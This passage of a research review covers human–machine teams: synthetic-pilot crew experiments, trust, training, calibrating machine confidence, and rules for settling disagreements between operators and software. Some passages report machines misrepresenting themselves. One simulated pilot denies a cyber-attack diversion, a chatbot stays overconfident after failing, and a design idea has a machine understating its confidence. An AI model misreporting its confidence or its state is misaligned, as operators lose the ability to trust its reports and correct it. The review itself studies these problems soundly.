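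The machine could answer questions but seldom offered information before it was asked. Its crewmates also volunteered less. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, attribute this to entrainment, in which one member's communication habits spread to the rest of the crew. On this account, if the pilot never announces the altitude, the photographer learns not to announce anything either. By contrast, the experimenter's crews shared more information when the pilot passed it on early.

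The machine crews seem to have both pushed and pulled less information. They made only five or six inquiries per mission, fewer than the novices ever did, which doesn't quite fit the final report's description of them as pulling more than they pushed. The templates may also have contributed to this, because people told to send one complete, carefully worded message per waypoint have less reason to chat about anything else. The experiment can't separate the effect of those instructions from the effect of the pilot's silence.

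The experimenter's success reflects teamwork rather than flying experience. The script covered when to send and request information, and these crews differed most from the novice crews in teamwork. Their average mission score was 60% higher, although only one of the three crew members had changed.

### When people only believe the pilot is a machine

People might treat a crewmate differently just because they think it is a machine. Cooke and colleagues tested this before the machine pilot was ready. In 20 crews, a human participant flew the aircraft from a separate room. The researchers told the navigators and photographers in ten crews that the pilot was a person at another site, and those in the other ten that the pilot was synthetic.

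Labeling the pilot "human" or "synthetic" made almost no difference to mission scores, which averaged 259 and 256 respectively. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, had reported from preliminary observations that people ignored the supposed machine and sent it terse messages. In the full data, however, crews with a "synthetic" pilot did not communicate less. They sent an average of 109 messages per mission, compared with 102 for crews with a "human" pilot, and the difference was not significant.

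People who thought the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a crewmate and were more eager to work with it again. They also made more suggestions (696, against 511), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a need to control the automation. The statistical support for this interpretation is weak because the overall difference was not significant.

Later analyses of the same experiment found that crews told their pilot was "synthetic" planned less and processed individual targets less efficiently. Being told this may therefore explain some of the inefficiency seen in crews with a real machine pilot. But when the researchers asked afterwards, 90% of the participants who had supposedly flown with a machine agreed that they had suspected the pilot was human. The question was leading, so the real proportion was probably lower. Even so, the experiment is a weak test of how people behave when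 they are sure their pilot is a machine.

A newer experiment found a much larger effect. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had crews of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the view. Ten crews consisted of three people new to the task. In 12 others, two newcomers flew with "Alice", an expert experimenter whom the researchers presented as an advanced AI.

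The all-human crews passed through significantly more rings (p = 0.0001), even though their third member was a beginner. The gap was not significant on easy courses or in the first session. Alice's crewmates spoke less than members of the all-human crews and moved their controls more often. Qin and colleagues think these crewmates were trying to compensate for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings.

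This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of belief, because Alice also behaved differently from a beginner. The researchers also ran all the human crews first and recruited new people for the second phase, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result might differ from Arizona's because of the task. Overcorrecting a spacecraft's course can make the whole crew miss the ring, while typing an unnecessary suggestion wastes a few seconds.

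Alice, the machine member, spoke more often and for longer than the other crew members, yet they talked less than people did in all-human crews. This doesn't fit well with entrainment, the idea that people adjust their speech to match their partner's, because a talkative partner evidently doesn't always get others to talk more.

### Failures and trust

A machine crewmate will sometimes fail, and the others have to notice. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports on 22 crews who flew ten missions on two days one or two weeks apart. A trained experimenter played the machine pilot, using roughly the same vocabulary as the real one. The researchers introduced three kinds of problem.

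| Problem | What the crew had to do | Overcome |
|---|---|---|
| A display lost its flight data | Send the missing data to whoever needed it | 65% |
| The pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate the crew's needs | Keep sending the correct information | 64% |
| A cyber-attack diverted the aircraft to enemy territory while the pilot denied it | Notice the diversion and report it | 41% |

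The attack is the closest of these to a disagreement between an operator and a decision support system. The pilot's messages gave one destination and the aircraft's course indicated another, so the crew had to decide which to believe. Thirteen of the 22 crews failed to raise the alarm, even though the researchers had pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigators during training. The attack came only once, late in the final mission, so tiredness may have contributed.

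Trust in the machine pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the first day and the second, a sensible response to its repeated failures. The study had no crews with an equally unreliable human pilot, so it can't show whether people lose trust in machines faster than in each other. Participants trusted their human crewmate more than the machine. They were more comfortable giving the human a critical task they couldn't monitor (3.63, against 2.67).

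McNeese and colleagues also report that the weakest crews trusted the machine less than the medium and strong crews did, but their figures support only part of this claim. Answers differed significantly between groups on only one question about the machine. Weak crews averaged 3.31 on it, medium crews 4.35 and strong crews 3.79, and only the gap between weak and medium crews was significant. Trust between the two people varied more clearly with performance. Members of weak crews were much more likely to wish they could keep an eye on each other (4.00, against 2.50 in strong crews). Distrust could have hurt performance, or missing targets repeatedly could have made the two people doubt each other.

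### Training a mixed crew

Johnson and colleagues tested whether training could help with these problems. They gave each of 30 crews one of three kinds of training, then had them fly five missions. An experimenter again played the machine pilot.

In coordination training, the pilot set an example during a single practice mission by passing on information sooner and asking for a missing item after 20 seconds instead of 60. In calibration training, the researchers told people that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and let them experience one. A third group received only the basic training.

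The researchers measured volunteering as the ratio of times crew members offered information to times they asked for it. Crews with coordination training had higher ratios than both other groups. They also processed targets more efficiently than crews with basic training (p = 0.007) and overcame more of the pilot's own failures (p = 0.024). They were no better at handling equipment faults, which often required them to send information by an unfamiliar route.

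Calibration training kept trust steadier but did not improve performance. The effect on trust appeared only in answers to the single statement "I trusted the pilot", not in a longer questionnaire. The researchers had expected the reverse pattern for failures, with coordination training helping with equipment faults and calibration training helping with the pilot's mistakes. Apparently, people who knew the pilot was unreliable still didn't know what to do about it. They had no other way to fly the aircraft, so they had to keep working with the pilot whether they trusted it or not.

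Johnson and colleagues attribute the success of coordination training to the pilot's example. But the slides for that group also explained what information each member had and encouraged people to share it, so the slides might account for some or even most of the benefit.

### A person in the robot's place

A more capable machine might need fewer instructions. Bartlett (2015), in *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue*, estimated the benefit of this by having people play the robot. In each of 20 pairs, one person searched a damaged building in the video game Minecraft while the other, behind a divider, marked the searcher's finds on a map. Ten searchers acted only on explicit instructions, like a remotely controlled robot. The other ten made their own plans and decisions.

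Pairs with an independent searcher averaged 22.6 points out of 38, compared with 17.5 for other pairs. In those pairs, the person with the map also reported a lower workload and spoke about 230 words rather than 940. This suggests that an operator could talk much less when working with an independent robot.

The difference in scores is less certain. It became statistically significant only after Bartlett adjusted for five measures of the participants' spatial ability and employment. Without that adjustment, the p-value is about 0.18, calculated from the printed averages and spreads. Only the independent searchers had their own copy of the map, so they differed from the remotely controlled ones in more than independence.

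Bartlett and Cooke (2015) reported in *Human-robot teaming in urban search and rescue* that an independent searcher also improved the operator's situation awareness. According to the thesis, operators with an independent searcher marked 9.0 of the 18 rooms correctly and the others marked 6.6, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.299).

### Crewmates built on language models

The Arizona pilot needed templates and could not cope with typing errors. Language models handle ordinary messages far better, so they are unlikely to have the same reading difficulties or make the mistakes that followed from them. They may also be less silent than the pilot was. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) compared how people and language models instruct a partner to arrange items on a page. People gave their instructions bit by bit, while all but one of the models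 tended to describe the entire layout in their first message.

Sharing all the information at once can be less useful than sharing each piece when a teammate needs it. A pilot who announces the altitudes for all 12 targets at take-off pushes a lot of information, but the photographer still has to find the right figure 30 minutes later, when it may have changed.

Research by Zhang and colleagues (2023), summarised in *The AI Collaborator* (2024), suggests that an AI teammate that communicates proactively can help people trust it and stay aware of the situation. An experiment with a real language model had less encouraging results. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), Vitry, Maeder and colleagues put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a humanoid robot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the pairs, the robot replied only when someone used its name. For the others, it responded to everything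 anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds without an interaction.

The talkative robot averaged 98 exchanges with each pair, compared with 29 for the quiet one, but did not significantly improve performance. Ten of its 14 pairs escaped, compared with 13 of the 14 with the quiet robot. The paper reports this difference as a trend (p = 0.077), but that figure matches a test that counts each person separately, although partners always succeeded or failed together. Counting pairs gives p ≈ 0.33, so the difference could easily be chance. The robot also didn't know the puzzles or their solutions, which limited how well it could anticipate what people needed, whereas the Arizona experimenter knew exactly what each crewmate would need for the next photograph.

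Partners can use language fluently and still misunderstand each other. The 2026 study *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* compared pairs of people with pairs that included a model able to process images and text. One partner described baskets so that the other could identify them. The mixed pairs did worse, especially when the model gave the descriptions, and people rated human partners as better collaborators.

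None of these newer experiments put a language model in a vehicle crew, so they can't show how well one would do as the pilot. The Arizona findings on trust and training also depend partly on the old technology, because the experimenters who played the machine imitated its limited vocabulary. People's expectations have probably changed too. When Cooke and colleagues told participants that their pilot was synthetic, few people had ever talked with a capable machine. In the escape room, participants who had experience with language models solved the early puzzles faster when the robot waited for them to speak to it.

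## What has to change when one partner is a machine?

A person and a machine can settle disagreements with the same rule as two people, but the designers have more work to do beforehand. Two operators who have driven the same robots tend to be unsure for similar reasons, whereas a machine calculates its confidence. Before a crew relies on the machine's confidence, the designers have to find out how often it is right when it reports 80% confidence, and how often it makes the same mistakes as the operator. Neither problem arose in the robot experiment, because the simulated machine's confidence ratings came from people and its mistakes were random.

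### How a machine arrives at a probability

A neural network, the kind of software behind most current AI, learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. To choose between two robots, it computes a score for each. The standard conversion turns the difference between the scores, d, into a probability that the higher-scoring robot is better:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give 50% confidence, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. But the network may not be right 88% of the time when it reports 88%. A large network can learn to get nearly all its training examples right, and further training then mostly pushes the scores apart and the reported confidence towards 100%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks could become worse calibrated even as they made fewer mistakes. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) reports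 that networks tend to be overconfident.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides d by a constant T, the "temperature", before the conversion. Designers choose the T that makes the right answers most probable on examples they kept out of training.

| Difference in scores | Confidence before correction | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
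| 4 | 98% | 88% |

If the score difference is 2 and an operator who is 80% sure disagrees with the machine, the pair would use the machine's choice without the correction and the operator's choice with it.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that temperature scaling does not affect accuracy, because the same option still has the higher score. In a choice between two options, temperature scaling also keeps the machine's answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC2 does not change.

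An ensemble, which combines several estimates, can change that order. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a version of this for models that turn camera images and written instructions into motor commands. They gave the model the same instruction in several wordings and averaged its confidence. If one wording gives 95% and another 55%, the average is 75%, and the gap suggests that the 95% depended on the wording. They also used Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scaling factor, and fitted it separately for each part of the robot's action.

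With a language model, designers can also ask for its confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) did this, but cautions that the answer need not match the probabilities the model computes for its words. Designers therefore have to test whichever figure the rule will use. In a drawing game described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an older version of Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 sketches right. It got fewer than one in 20 right, then estimated that it had got 14.4 right. Newer models may do better, but a partner that stays confident after failing would keep winning disagreements under maximum confidence slating (MCS).

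### Unfamiliar surroundings

How well a correction works depends on the examples it was based on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data. Both accuracy and calibration got worse.

A network computes scores for any image, even one unlike its training images. Suppose designers have tuned a machine in clean tunnels, where it is right 73% of the time when it reports 73% confidence. In a dusty tunnel it may be right only 55% of the time, but it will still report 73% if its scores differ by as much as before. An operator who sees the dust will probably lower their own confidence rating. MCS would then favour the machine more often, even though the machine had become less reliable.

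Designers can reduce this risk by collecting examples in dust, smoke and poor light, and by checking whether the members of an ensemble disagree more in those conditions. Because they can't collect examples from a building that has not yet collapsed, a crew also needs to know which conditions the designers tested, so that it can stop using the machine's ratings in any others.

### Combining two probabilities

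If both partners report true probabilities and their evidence is independent, the exact way to combine their reports is to multiply their odds, as the ideal judge did in the fact-checking example. Adding the logarithms of the odds is equivalent and easier to compare with MCS. The method also assumes that, before anyone drives, each robot is equally likely to be the better one.

Suppose the operator gives robot 1 a 60% chance of being better, and the machine gives robot 2 a 75% chance. The operator's odds are 1.5 to 1, with a logarithm of 0.41, and the machine's are 3 to 1, with a logarithm of 1.10. Because the two partners favour different robots, we subtract the smaller logarithm from the larger. This leaves 0.69 in favour of robot 2, which is odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that robot 2 is better.

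With two partners, this method always picks the same robot as MCS, because the more confident partner has the larger log-odds. It also shows how sure the pair should be. A crew that adopted the machine's answer and its rating would think the chance of a mistake was one in four, when it is one in three. The higher risk might justify driving both robots again.

The two methods can differ when there are three partners. If two operators are each 60% sure of robot 1 and the machine is 65% sure of robot 2, MCS picks robot 2. Adding the log-odds gives robot 1 a 55% chance, because the operators' two opinions together outweigh the machine's slightly stronger one.

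They can also differ when one robot was favoured beforehand. Suppose robot 1 was better on 70% of earlier runs and both partners have allowed for this. The operator gives robot 1 a 65% chance, and the machine gives robot 2 a 60% chance. MCS picks robot 1 because the operator is more confident. But the operator started at 70%, so the drive must have slightly lowered their estimate for robot 1. Both estimates already include the earlier runs, and combining them so that those runs count only once gives robot 2 a 65% chance.

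Reporting true probabilities would also prevent the loss seen in unequal human pairs, because the weaker partner's confidence would fully reflect how unreliable their impressions were. If both partners do this and their evidence is independent, the pair can't do worse on average than its better member.

A crew can convert an operator's confidence ratings into probabilities using a record of past choices. The typical operator in the earlier AUROC2 example was right on 89% of choices rated 4, 74% of those rated 3, 57% of those rated 2 and 47% of those rated 1. If the machine reports 80%, the crew should therefore follow it over an operator who gives a rating of 3, but follow the operator if the rating is 4. This is one way to apply Bhattacharyya and colleagues' advice that the machine's confidence should suit the person it works with. But it takes a lot of data. The operator rated only 28 choices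 as 4, so the true figure for that rating could easily be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

### When both partners make the same mistakes

Independence is harder to arrange than calibration. The table compares two pairs over 100 choices. All four partners are right 70% of the time, but in the second pair both partners are wrong on the same 20 choices.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
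| Both right | 49 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 20 |
| Partners disagree | 42 | 20 |
| Right in total, if the rule settles 64% of disagreements correctly | 76 | 73 |
| Right in total, if the rule settles every disagreement correctly | 91 | 80 |
| Chance that an answer both partners give is right | 84% | 75% |

As in the earlier example of a system watching the operator's video, a second partner that makes some of the same mistakes as the first brings only half the benefit. Better confidence ratings can't restore the lost benefit.

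Agreement is also weaker evidence when partners tend to make the same mistakes. If both partners report a 70% probability for the same robot, adding their log-odds gives a combined probability of 84%, but the pair with shared mistakes is right only 75% of the time when it agrees. A crew that relied on the 84% figure might skip a check it needed.

Some evidence suggests that machines make different mistakes from people. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed six sets of judgements about skin cancer, faked videos, world events and whether offenders would be arrested again. They measured agreement beyond what the partners' accuracy alone would produce, on a scale where 0 means no such agreement and 1 means the partners always agree. The pair with shared mistakes in the table would score 0.52.

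In five of the six sets, two people resembled each other more than a person resembled the machine. The typical difference ranged from 0.09 for faked videos to 0.70 for one set of forecasts. In the sixth, on rearrests, people resembled the machine very slightly more than they resembled each other. A machine may therefore often be a more useful second opinion than an equally accurate person.

None of these judgements involved robots. Designers can make a machine less likely to share the operator's mistakes by giving it evidence other than the operator's video, such as the recorded times of each command and each wheel movement. A fault in the radio link could still mislead both partners.

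### Why calibration is not enough

Checking each partner's calibration separately doesn't show how their mistakes overlap. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two calibrated partners can fail for this reason. The invented example below shows how MCS can fail this way.

| Operator's answer | Machine's answer | Better robot | Cases in 100 |
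|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, 80% sure | Robot 1, 80% sure | Robot 1 | 60 |
| Robot 1, 80% sure | Robot 2, 60% sure | Robot 2 | 15 |
| Robot 2, 60% sure | Robot 1, 80% sure | Robot 2 | 15 |
| Robot 2, 60% sure | Robot 2, 60% sure | Robot 1 | 10 |

In this example, both partners are perfectly calibrated. Each reports 80% confidence on 75 choices and gets 60 of them right, and reports 60% confidence on 25 choices and gets 15 right. Alone, each would be right 75% of the time. But whenever they disagree, the less confident partner is right. MCS, which takes the more confident partner's answer, gets all 30 disagreements wrong, so the pair is right only 60% of the time. Adding the partners' log-odds picks the same answers, so it does equally badly.

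An 80% rating is accurate on average across all the choices where a partner gives it, but it may be far too high for those where the other partner disagrees. Koriat's misleading questions are a milder, real-life example. When people disagreed about them, the more confident person was usually wrong.

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate partner, however the partners' reports and mistakes are related. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same partner, with one exception, described below. The theorem covers averaging, majority votes and every other fixed way of turning calibrated probabilities into an answer.

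Peng and colleagues prove this using cases like those in the table. If a rule doesn't always follow partner A, it must go against A on some pair of reports. They construct a set of cases around that pair in which the rule does worse than A and no better than B. They do the same for B, then mix the two sets so that the rule does worse than both partners.

The theorem describes the worst case, not the typical one, and pairs of people did gain from MCS. But it shows that calibrated confidence alone can't have produced those gains. The partners' mistakes in the robot experiments also seem to have been largely unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues describe their problem in the theorem's terms, as two calibrated partners whose more confident answer prevails, but a real machine could meet that description and still make the pair worse.

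The exception is a partner who is completely certain. If a calibrated partner reports 100% confidence, its answer is always right, so following it is safe whatever the other partner reports. This does not hold at 95%. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one partner the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. For example, an operator might choose the robot while software blocks any robot with a flat battery. Such overrides work best when they rely on direct measurements, since a learned model that reports 100% in unfamiliar surroundings may be wrong.

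Otherwise, either the partners' mistakes must be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and a machine, or the pair needs a record of how both did on the same choices. In the example above, such a record would show that the less confident partner is right in every disagreement, and following that partner would raise accuracy to 90%. Crews could build a record in a simulator like the one in the robot experiments.

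### What current machines can do

The record has to cover each kind of task, because a machine's ability varies widely between tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested leading language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

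Astra's confidence would be useful in a joint decision only if it were close to 100% for walking and close to 0% for laundry. The test measured success on the tasks, but not how well the models predicted that success.

Results from one robot may not carry over to another. On the humanoid, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7. On an earlier robot-arm test, described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable scored 75 and Sol 78.

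A record can also go out of date quickly, so a crew that measured its machine three months ago could badly underrate the version it has now. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, tracks five sets of tasks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). In three months, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

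### Weighting a partner's answer

When one partner is better, a pair can give that partner's answer more weight. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, learn the weights from past choices. In its simplest form, their method computes:

log-odds of option 1 = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Each x is a partner's confidence, positive if they chose option 1 and negative if they chose option 2. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights w that best predict the right answers. A partner whose confident answers are often wrong gets a small weight. A partner who mostly repeats what the other already knows also gets a small weight, because the method fits both weights together.

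Yáñez and colleagues tested this on a task that neuroscientists found hard. Each item required telling the real summary of a published study from a version with altered results. The researchers combined 503 answers from 171 experts with those of three language models from 2023. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding a person improved every team of models. Different items were difficult for the experts and the models, and both tended to be right more often when they were more confident.

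When the researchers used only the answers, without the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer helped reliably. In a second task, recognising distorted pictures, adding a person helped just as much without the ratings. The value of confidence ratings therefore depends on the task, and crews would have to test them on their own tasks.

The reported p-values overstate the evidence that people helped, because the tests treat overlapping teams as separate observations. The researchers also chose models and test items on which people and machines performed fairly similarly. They note that a partner who is never wrong doesn't need a team, and that a vastly superior one may leave the others with nothing to add.

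A weaker partner can help only on choices where the stronger one is unsure. If a machine is 95% sure of every choice, and is right 95% of the time, an operator would have to be more than 95% sure to change the result. The crew would lose no accuracy by ignoring an operator who is never that sure. If the machine's confidence falls to 60% on some choices, an operator who is 70% sure, and is right 70% of the time when that sure, should decide those.

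### Deferring to a partner

Deferring means handing the whole decision to one partner in certain conditions. In methods called learning to defer, software learns from the joint record which partner does better on which kinds of case. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time in clear air and 55% in dust, while an operator is right 70% of the time in both. If half the choices are made in dust, the machine alone is right 72.5% of the time. Using the machine in clear air and the operator in dust raises that to 80%.

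This approach doesn't require either partner to rate their confidence, but the software has to recognise dust and have data on how both partners work in it. The theorem doesn't rule the approach out, because the approach uses information beyond the two partners' probabilities.

### Asking a second person

In the hybrid confirmation tree that Berger and colleagues propose, a person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, their answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person gives the final answer. The procedure uses no ratings or weights, and it ensures that at least one person approves the result.

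If each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability m and all their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the tree simplifies to:

p² + 2p(1 − p)m

A majority vote among two people and the machine has the same accuracy. The tree takes less effort because the second person is needed only when the first person and the machine disagree. The table shows the results when each person is right 70% of the time.

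| Machine alone | Hybrid confirmation tree | Three people voting | People needed per choice, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 78% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78% | 78% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 83% | 78% | 1.38 |
| 95% | 89% | 78% | 1.32 |

A three-person vote takes an average of 2.42 people per choice if the third person votes only to break a tie. The tree beats both the vote and the machine when the machine is right 70% to about 84% of the time. Above that, the people overrule too many of the machine's right answers.

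In the six real sets of judgements, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote by three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer people. It was also more accurate than votes by groups of 15. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in every set, even for rearrests, where the machine was only slightly better than people. Shared mistakes had narrowed the range in which the tree can be more accurate than both the vote and the machine. The results support using the tree where a person has to approve every decision, but not to improve on a machine that is already better than people.

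Designers can also adjust the tree to avoid the more serious kind of mistake. Suppose a crew must decide whether a passage is safe for a robot. If the machine rates the passage as safe only when it is nearly certain, the crew will usually need both people to say yes before the robot goes in. With a lower threshold, one person's yes will usually be enough.

For choosing between two robots, a tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time would settle more disagreements correctly than a confidence rule that is right in 64% of them. However, the tie-breaker would have to drive both robots first. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given on their own, whereas a real tie-breaker would know that the first two partners disagreed and might be tempted to side with a human colleague.

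### How people read a machine's confidence

In the advice setting, the operator also has to interpret the machine's confidence correctly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) distinguishes two ways this can fail. A calibration gap means that people's confidence in a model's answers matches its accuracy less closely than the model's own confidence does. A discrimination gap means that people are worse than the model at telling which of its answers are likely to be right. If the model conveys its confidence only through its wording, either gap can keep the operator from benefiting from a good confidence estimate.

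When a machine doesn't rate its confidence, people infer how confident it is. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), who also worked on the robot studies, tested this in seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first experiment, 113 people watched a partner pick which of two noisy images contained a pattern, then rated how confident the partner seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 54 when they believed the partner was a robot and 46 when they believed it was a person, although the same data determined both partners' behavior.

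The difference also appeared when the researchers called the partner a computer algorithm and when the questions were about countries' populations. It did not appear overall when the partner judged emotions from faces. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people credit machines with more confidence on tasks they expect machines to do well. To test this, they first showed people one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. When the two algorithms later performed equally well, people still rated the first as more confident (59 versus 55).

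People also judged quick answers to be more confident, especially when they came from a robot. Software that recommends a robot almost instantly may therefore seem sure of its choice even when it has computed that the options are nearly equal. Showing the number it computed next to the recommendation would at least give the operator a reason to doubt that impression.

One of the experiments tested whether people give way more readily to a machine than to another person, which the robot study did not test. Participants made their own choice, saw advice and could then switch. When the advice contradicted their choice, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the face-matching experiment, in which people rejected a lot of good advice from a machine, because people can follow a machine's advice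 more often than a person's and still follow it too rarely.

### When the operator's confidence drifts

Working with a machine can also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with a machine, then 40 alone again. The machine was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

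People's average confidence moved closer to the machine's while they worked with it, and afterwards stayed closer than at the start. Their accuracy didn't change. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the machine, so becoming more confident made their calibration worse. The experiment had no group that worked without the machine throughout, so practice may explain some of the change.

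A third of the participants worked under MCS, with ties settled at random. In this group, people with worse calibration had less accurate joint decisions (r = −0.43). The link was weaker among people who had the final say (r = −0.22). Ability may explain part of the link, because an overconfident person who is less accurate will also be worse calibrated.

The drift could make the pair less accurate than the machine alone. Suppose an operator is right 64% of the time and a machine 80%, with unrelated mistakes. If each always reported their true accuracy, MCS would follow the machine and the pair would be right 80% of the time. If the operator's ratings drifted up to 80%, every disagreement would be a tie, and settling the ties by coin flip would lower the pair's accuracy to 72%.

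The drift was smaller when people learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Regular practice sessions could give operators that feedback and would also provide up-to-date figures for converting their ratings. Under a joint decision rule, the operator doesn't need to see the machine's confidence. Hiding it would remove the cause of the drift, but would make it harder for the operator to notice when the machine had high confidence in something absurd.

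As another remedy, Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with machines that express less confidence. That might improve the operator's calibration, but the machine is also required to report true probabilities. If it understated its confidence, the rule would sometimes favor the operator when the machine was more likely to be right. Designers could show the operator one figure and use another in the rule, but an operator who found out would have good reason to distrust both.

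## Who should act when the operator and the machine disagree?

The machine can reasonably act first when the operator would be too slow or isn't paying attention. The operator needs to be able to overrule it when they have information it lacks, or when one kind of mistake would be far worse than the other.

A joint decision rule like maximum confidence slating (MCS) settles a single choice, such as which robot to send. Control of a moving robot is harder to settle, because the operator or machine that loses control can take it back a few seconds later. Most evidence on how operators and working software handle such disagreements comes from driving experiments.

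### How software decides to take over

In the mixed-initiative system that Chiou and colleagues built, either the operator or the software can change who is driving. The operator presses a button, and the software switches when the robot makes too little progress:

1. A planner with a map of the building, but no information about unexpected obstacles, computes how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination.
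2. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed to get an error, e.
3. It averages recent errors, so that a brief pause makes little difference.
4. If the average is large and the robot isn't reversing, the software hands control to the other partner.

At each reading, the software updates the average, E, as follows:

new E = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old E

If the robot stops completely, e reaches its maximum of 0.1 metres per second. If E starts at zero, it then passes 0.07, roughly the level that counts as large, after 20 readings. The researchers chose these values by replaying an earlier experiment and finding which best matched the moments when operators had decided to switch. They made an exception for reversing because a reversing driver is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

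The software checks only whether the current driver is doing badly. It doesn't estimate whether the other partner would do better, which MCS tries to do by comparing confidence ratings. If dust is blocking the robot's sensors while the operator is busy on the radio, the software may pass control from one partner to the other even though neither can drive well.

### Faster in simulation, less clear on a real robot

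Chiou and colleagues first tested the system with 16 people, who drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor, so the operator should have been driving there. In another they gave the operator a puzzle to solve, which made it better for the robot to drive itself.

| Who could switch | Time to finish | Reported workload | Switches per run |
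|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 419 s | 44 | 10.4 |
| Operator or software | 374 s | 33 | 13.6 |
| Software only | 392 s | 29 | 3.1 |

The differences in time were significant, but practice may explain some of them, because the "operator only" figures came from the same people's runs seven months earlier. When both partners could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and none for four people, which is few to account for a gain of 44 seconds. The software may also have helped just by being there, because people felt able to concentrate on the puzzle. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

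The researchers then had 12 people drive a real robot around a university building, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. People who could only drive by hand took 366 seconds on average. Those who could hand over to the software when they chose took 328 seconds, which was significantly less. When the software could also switch who was in control, the average was 350 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

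### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues blame the disappointing result on conflict for control, in which each partner keeps taking over from the other. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software's destination was still the centre of the room, so it treated the detour as poor driving and took over. The operators then took back control to finish reading.

Operators made 9.1 switches per run when only they could switch. With mixed-initiative control, where the software could switch too, the total was 15.1, of which the software made 3.4. The operators' own switches therefore rose by about 2.6, as we would expect if they reversed most of the software's. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer (r = 0.68), but the software may have intervened more often when people were driving slowly.

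Comparing confidence would not have settled this disagreement, because MCS needs two answers to the same question. The operator could be sure that the sign was worth reading, the software could report high confidence that the robot was off its path, and both would be right.

One remedy is to predict trouble before the robot reaches it. *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) compares Chiou and colleagues' software with a version that divides the route into areas. Before the robot enters each area, the new version looks up how well it is likely to perform there under manual and autonomous driving, then picks the better mode. Fourteen people used both versions in simulation.

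| Average per run | Reacts to poor progress | Predicts trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the experimenter counted | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts the operator reported | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Time to finish | 171 s | 178 s |
| Share of time under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Time to answer a side puzzle | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

Prediction greatly reduced conflict but did not make the run faster. Operators also answered the puzzles more slowly, probably because they spent more time driving. The test favored the new version, since the researchers had given it the locations of rough ground and sensor noise in advance. In a collapsed building, the software would have to detect these areas with its own cameras.

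Nine of the 14 participants preferred the predictive version. One preferred the older version, saying that its "silly mistakes" are easy to spot, whereas better software may make mistakes that are harder to detect. This is a fair worry about any improvement that makes operators less inclined to object.

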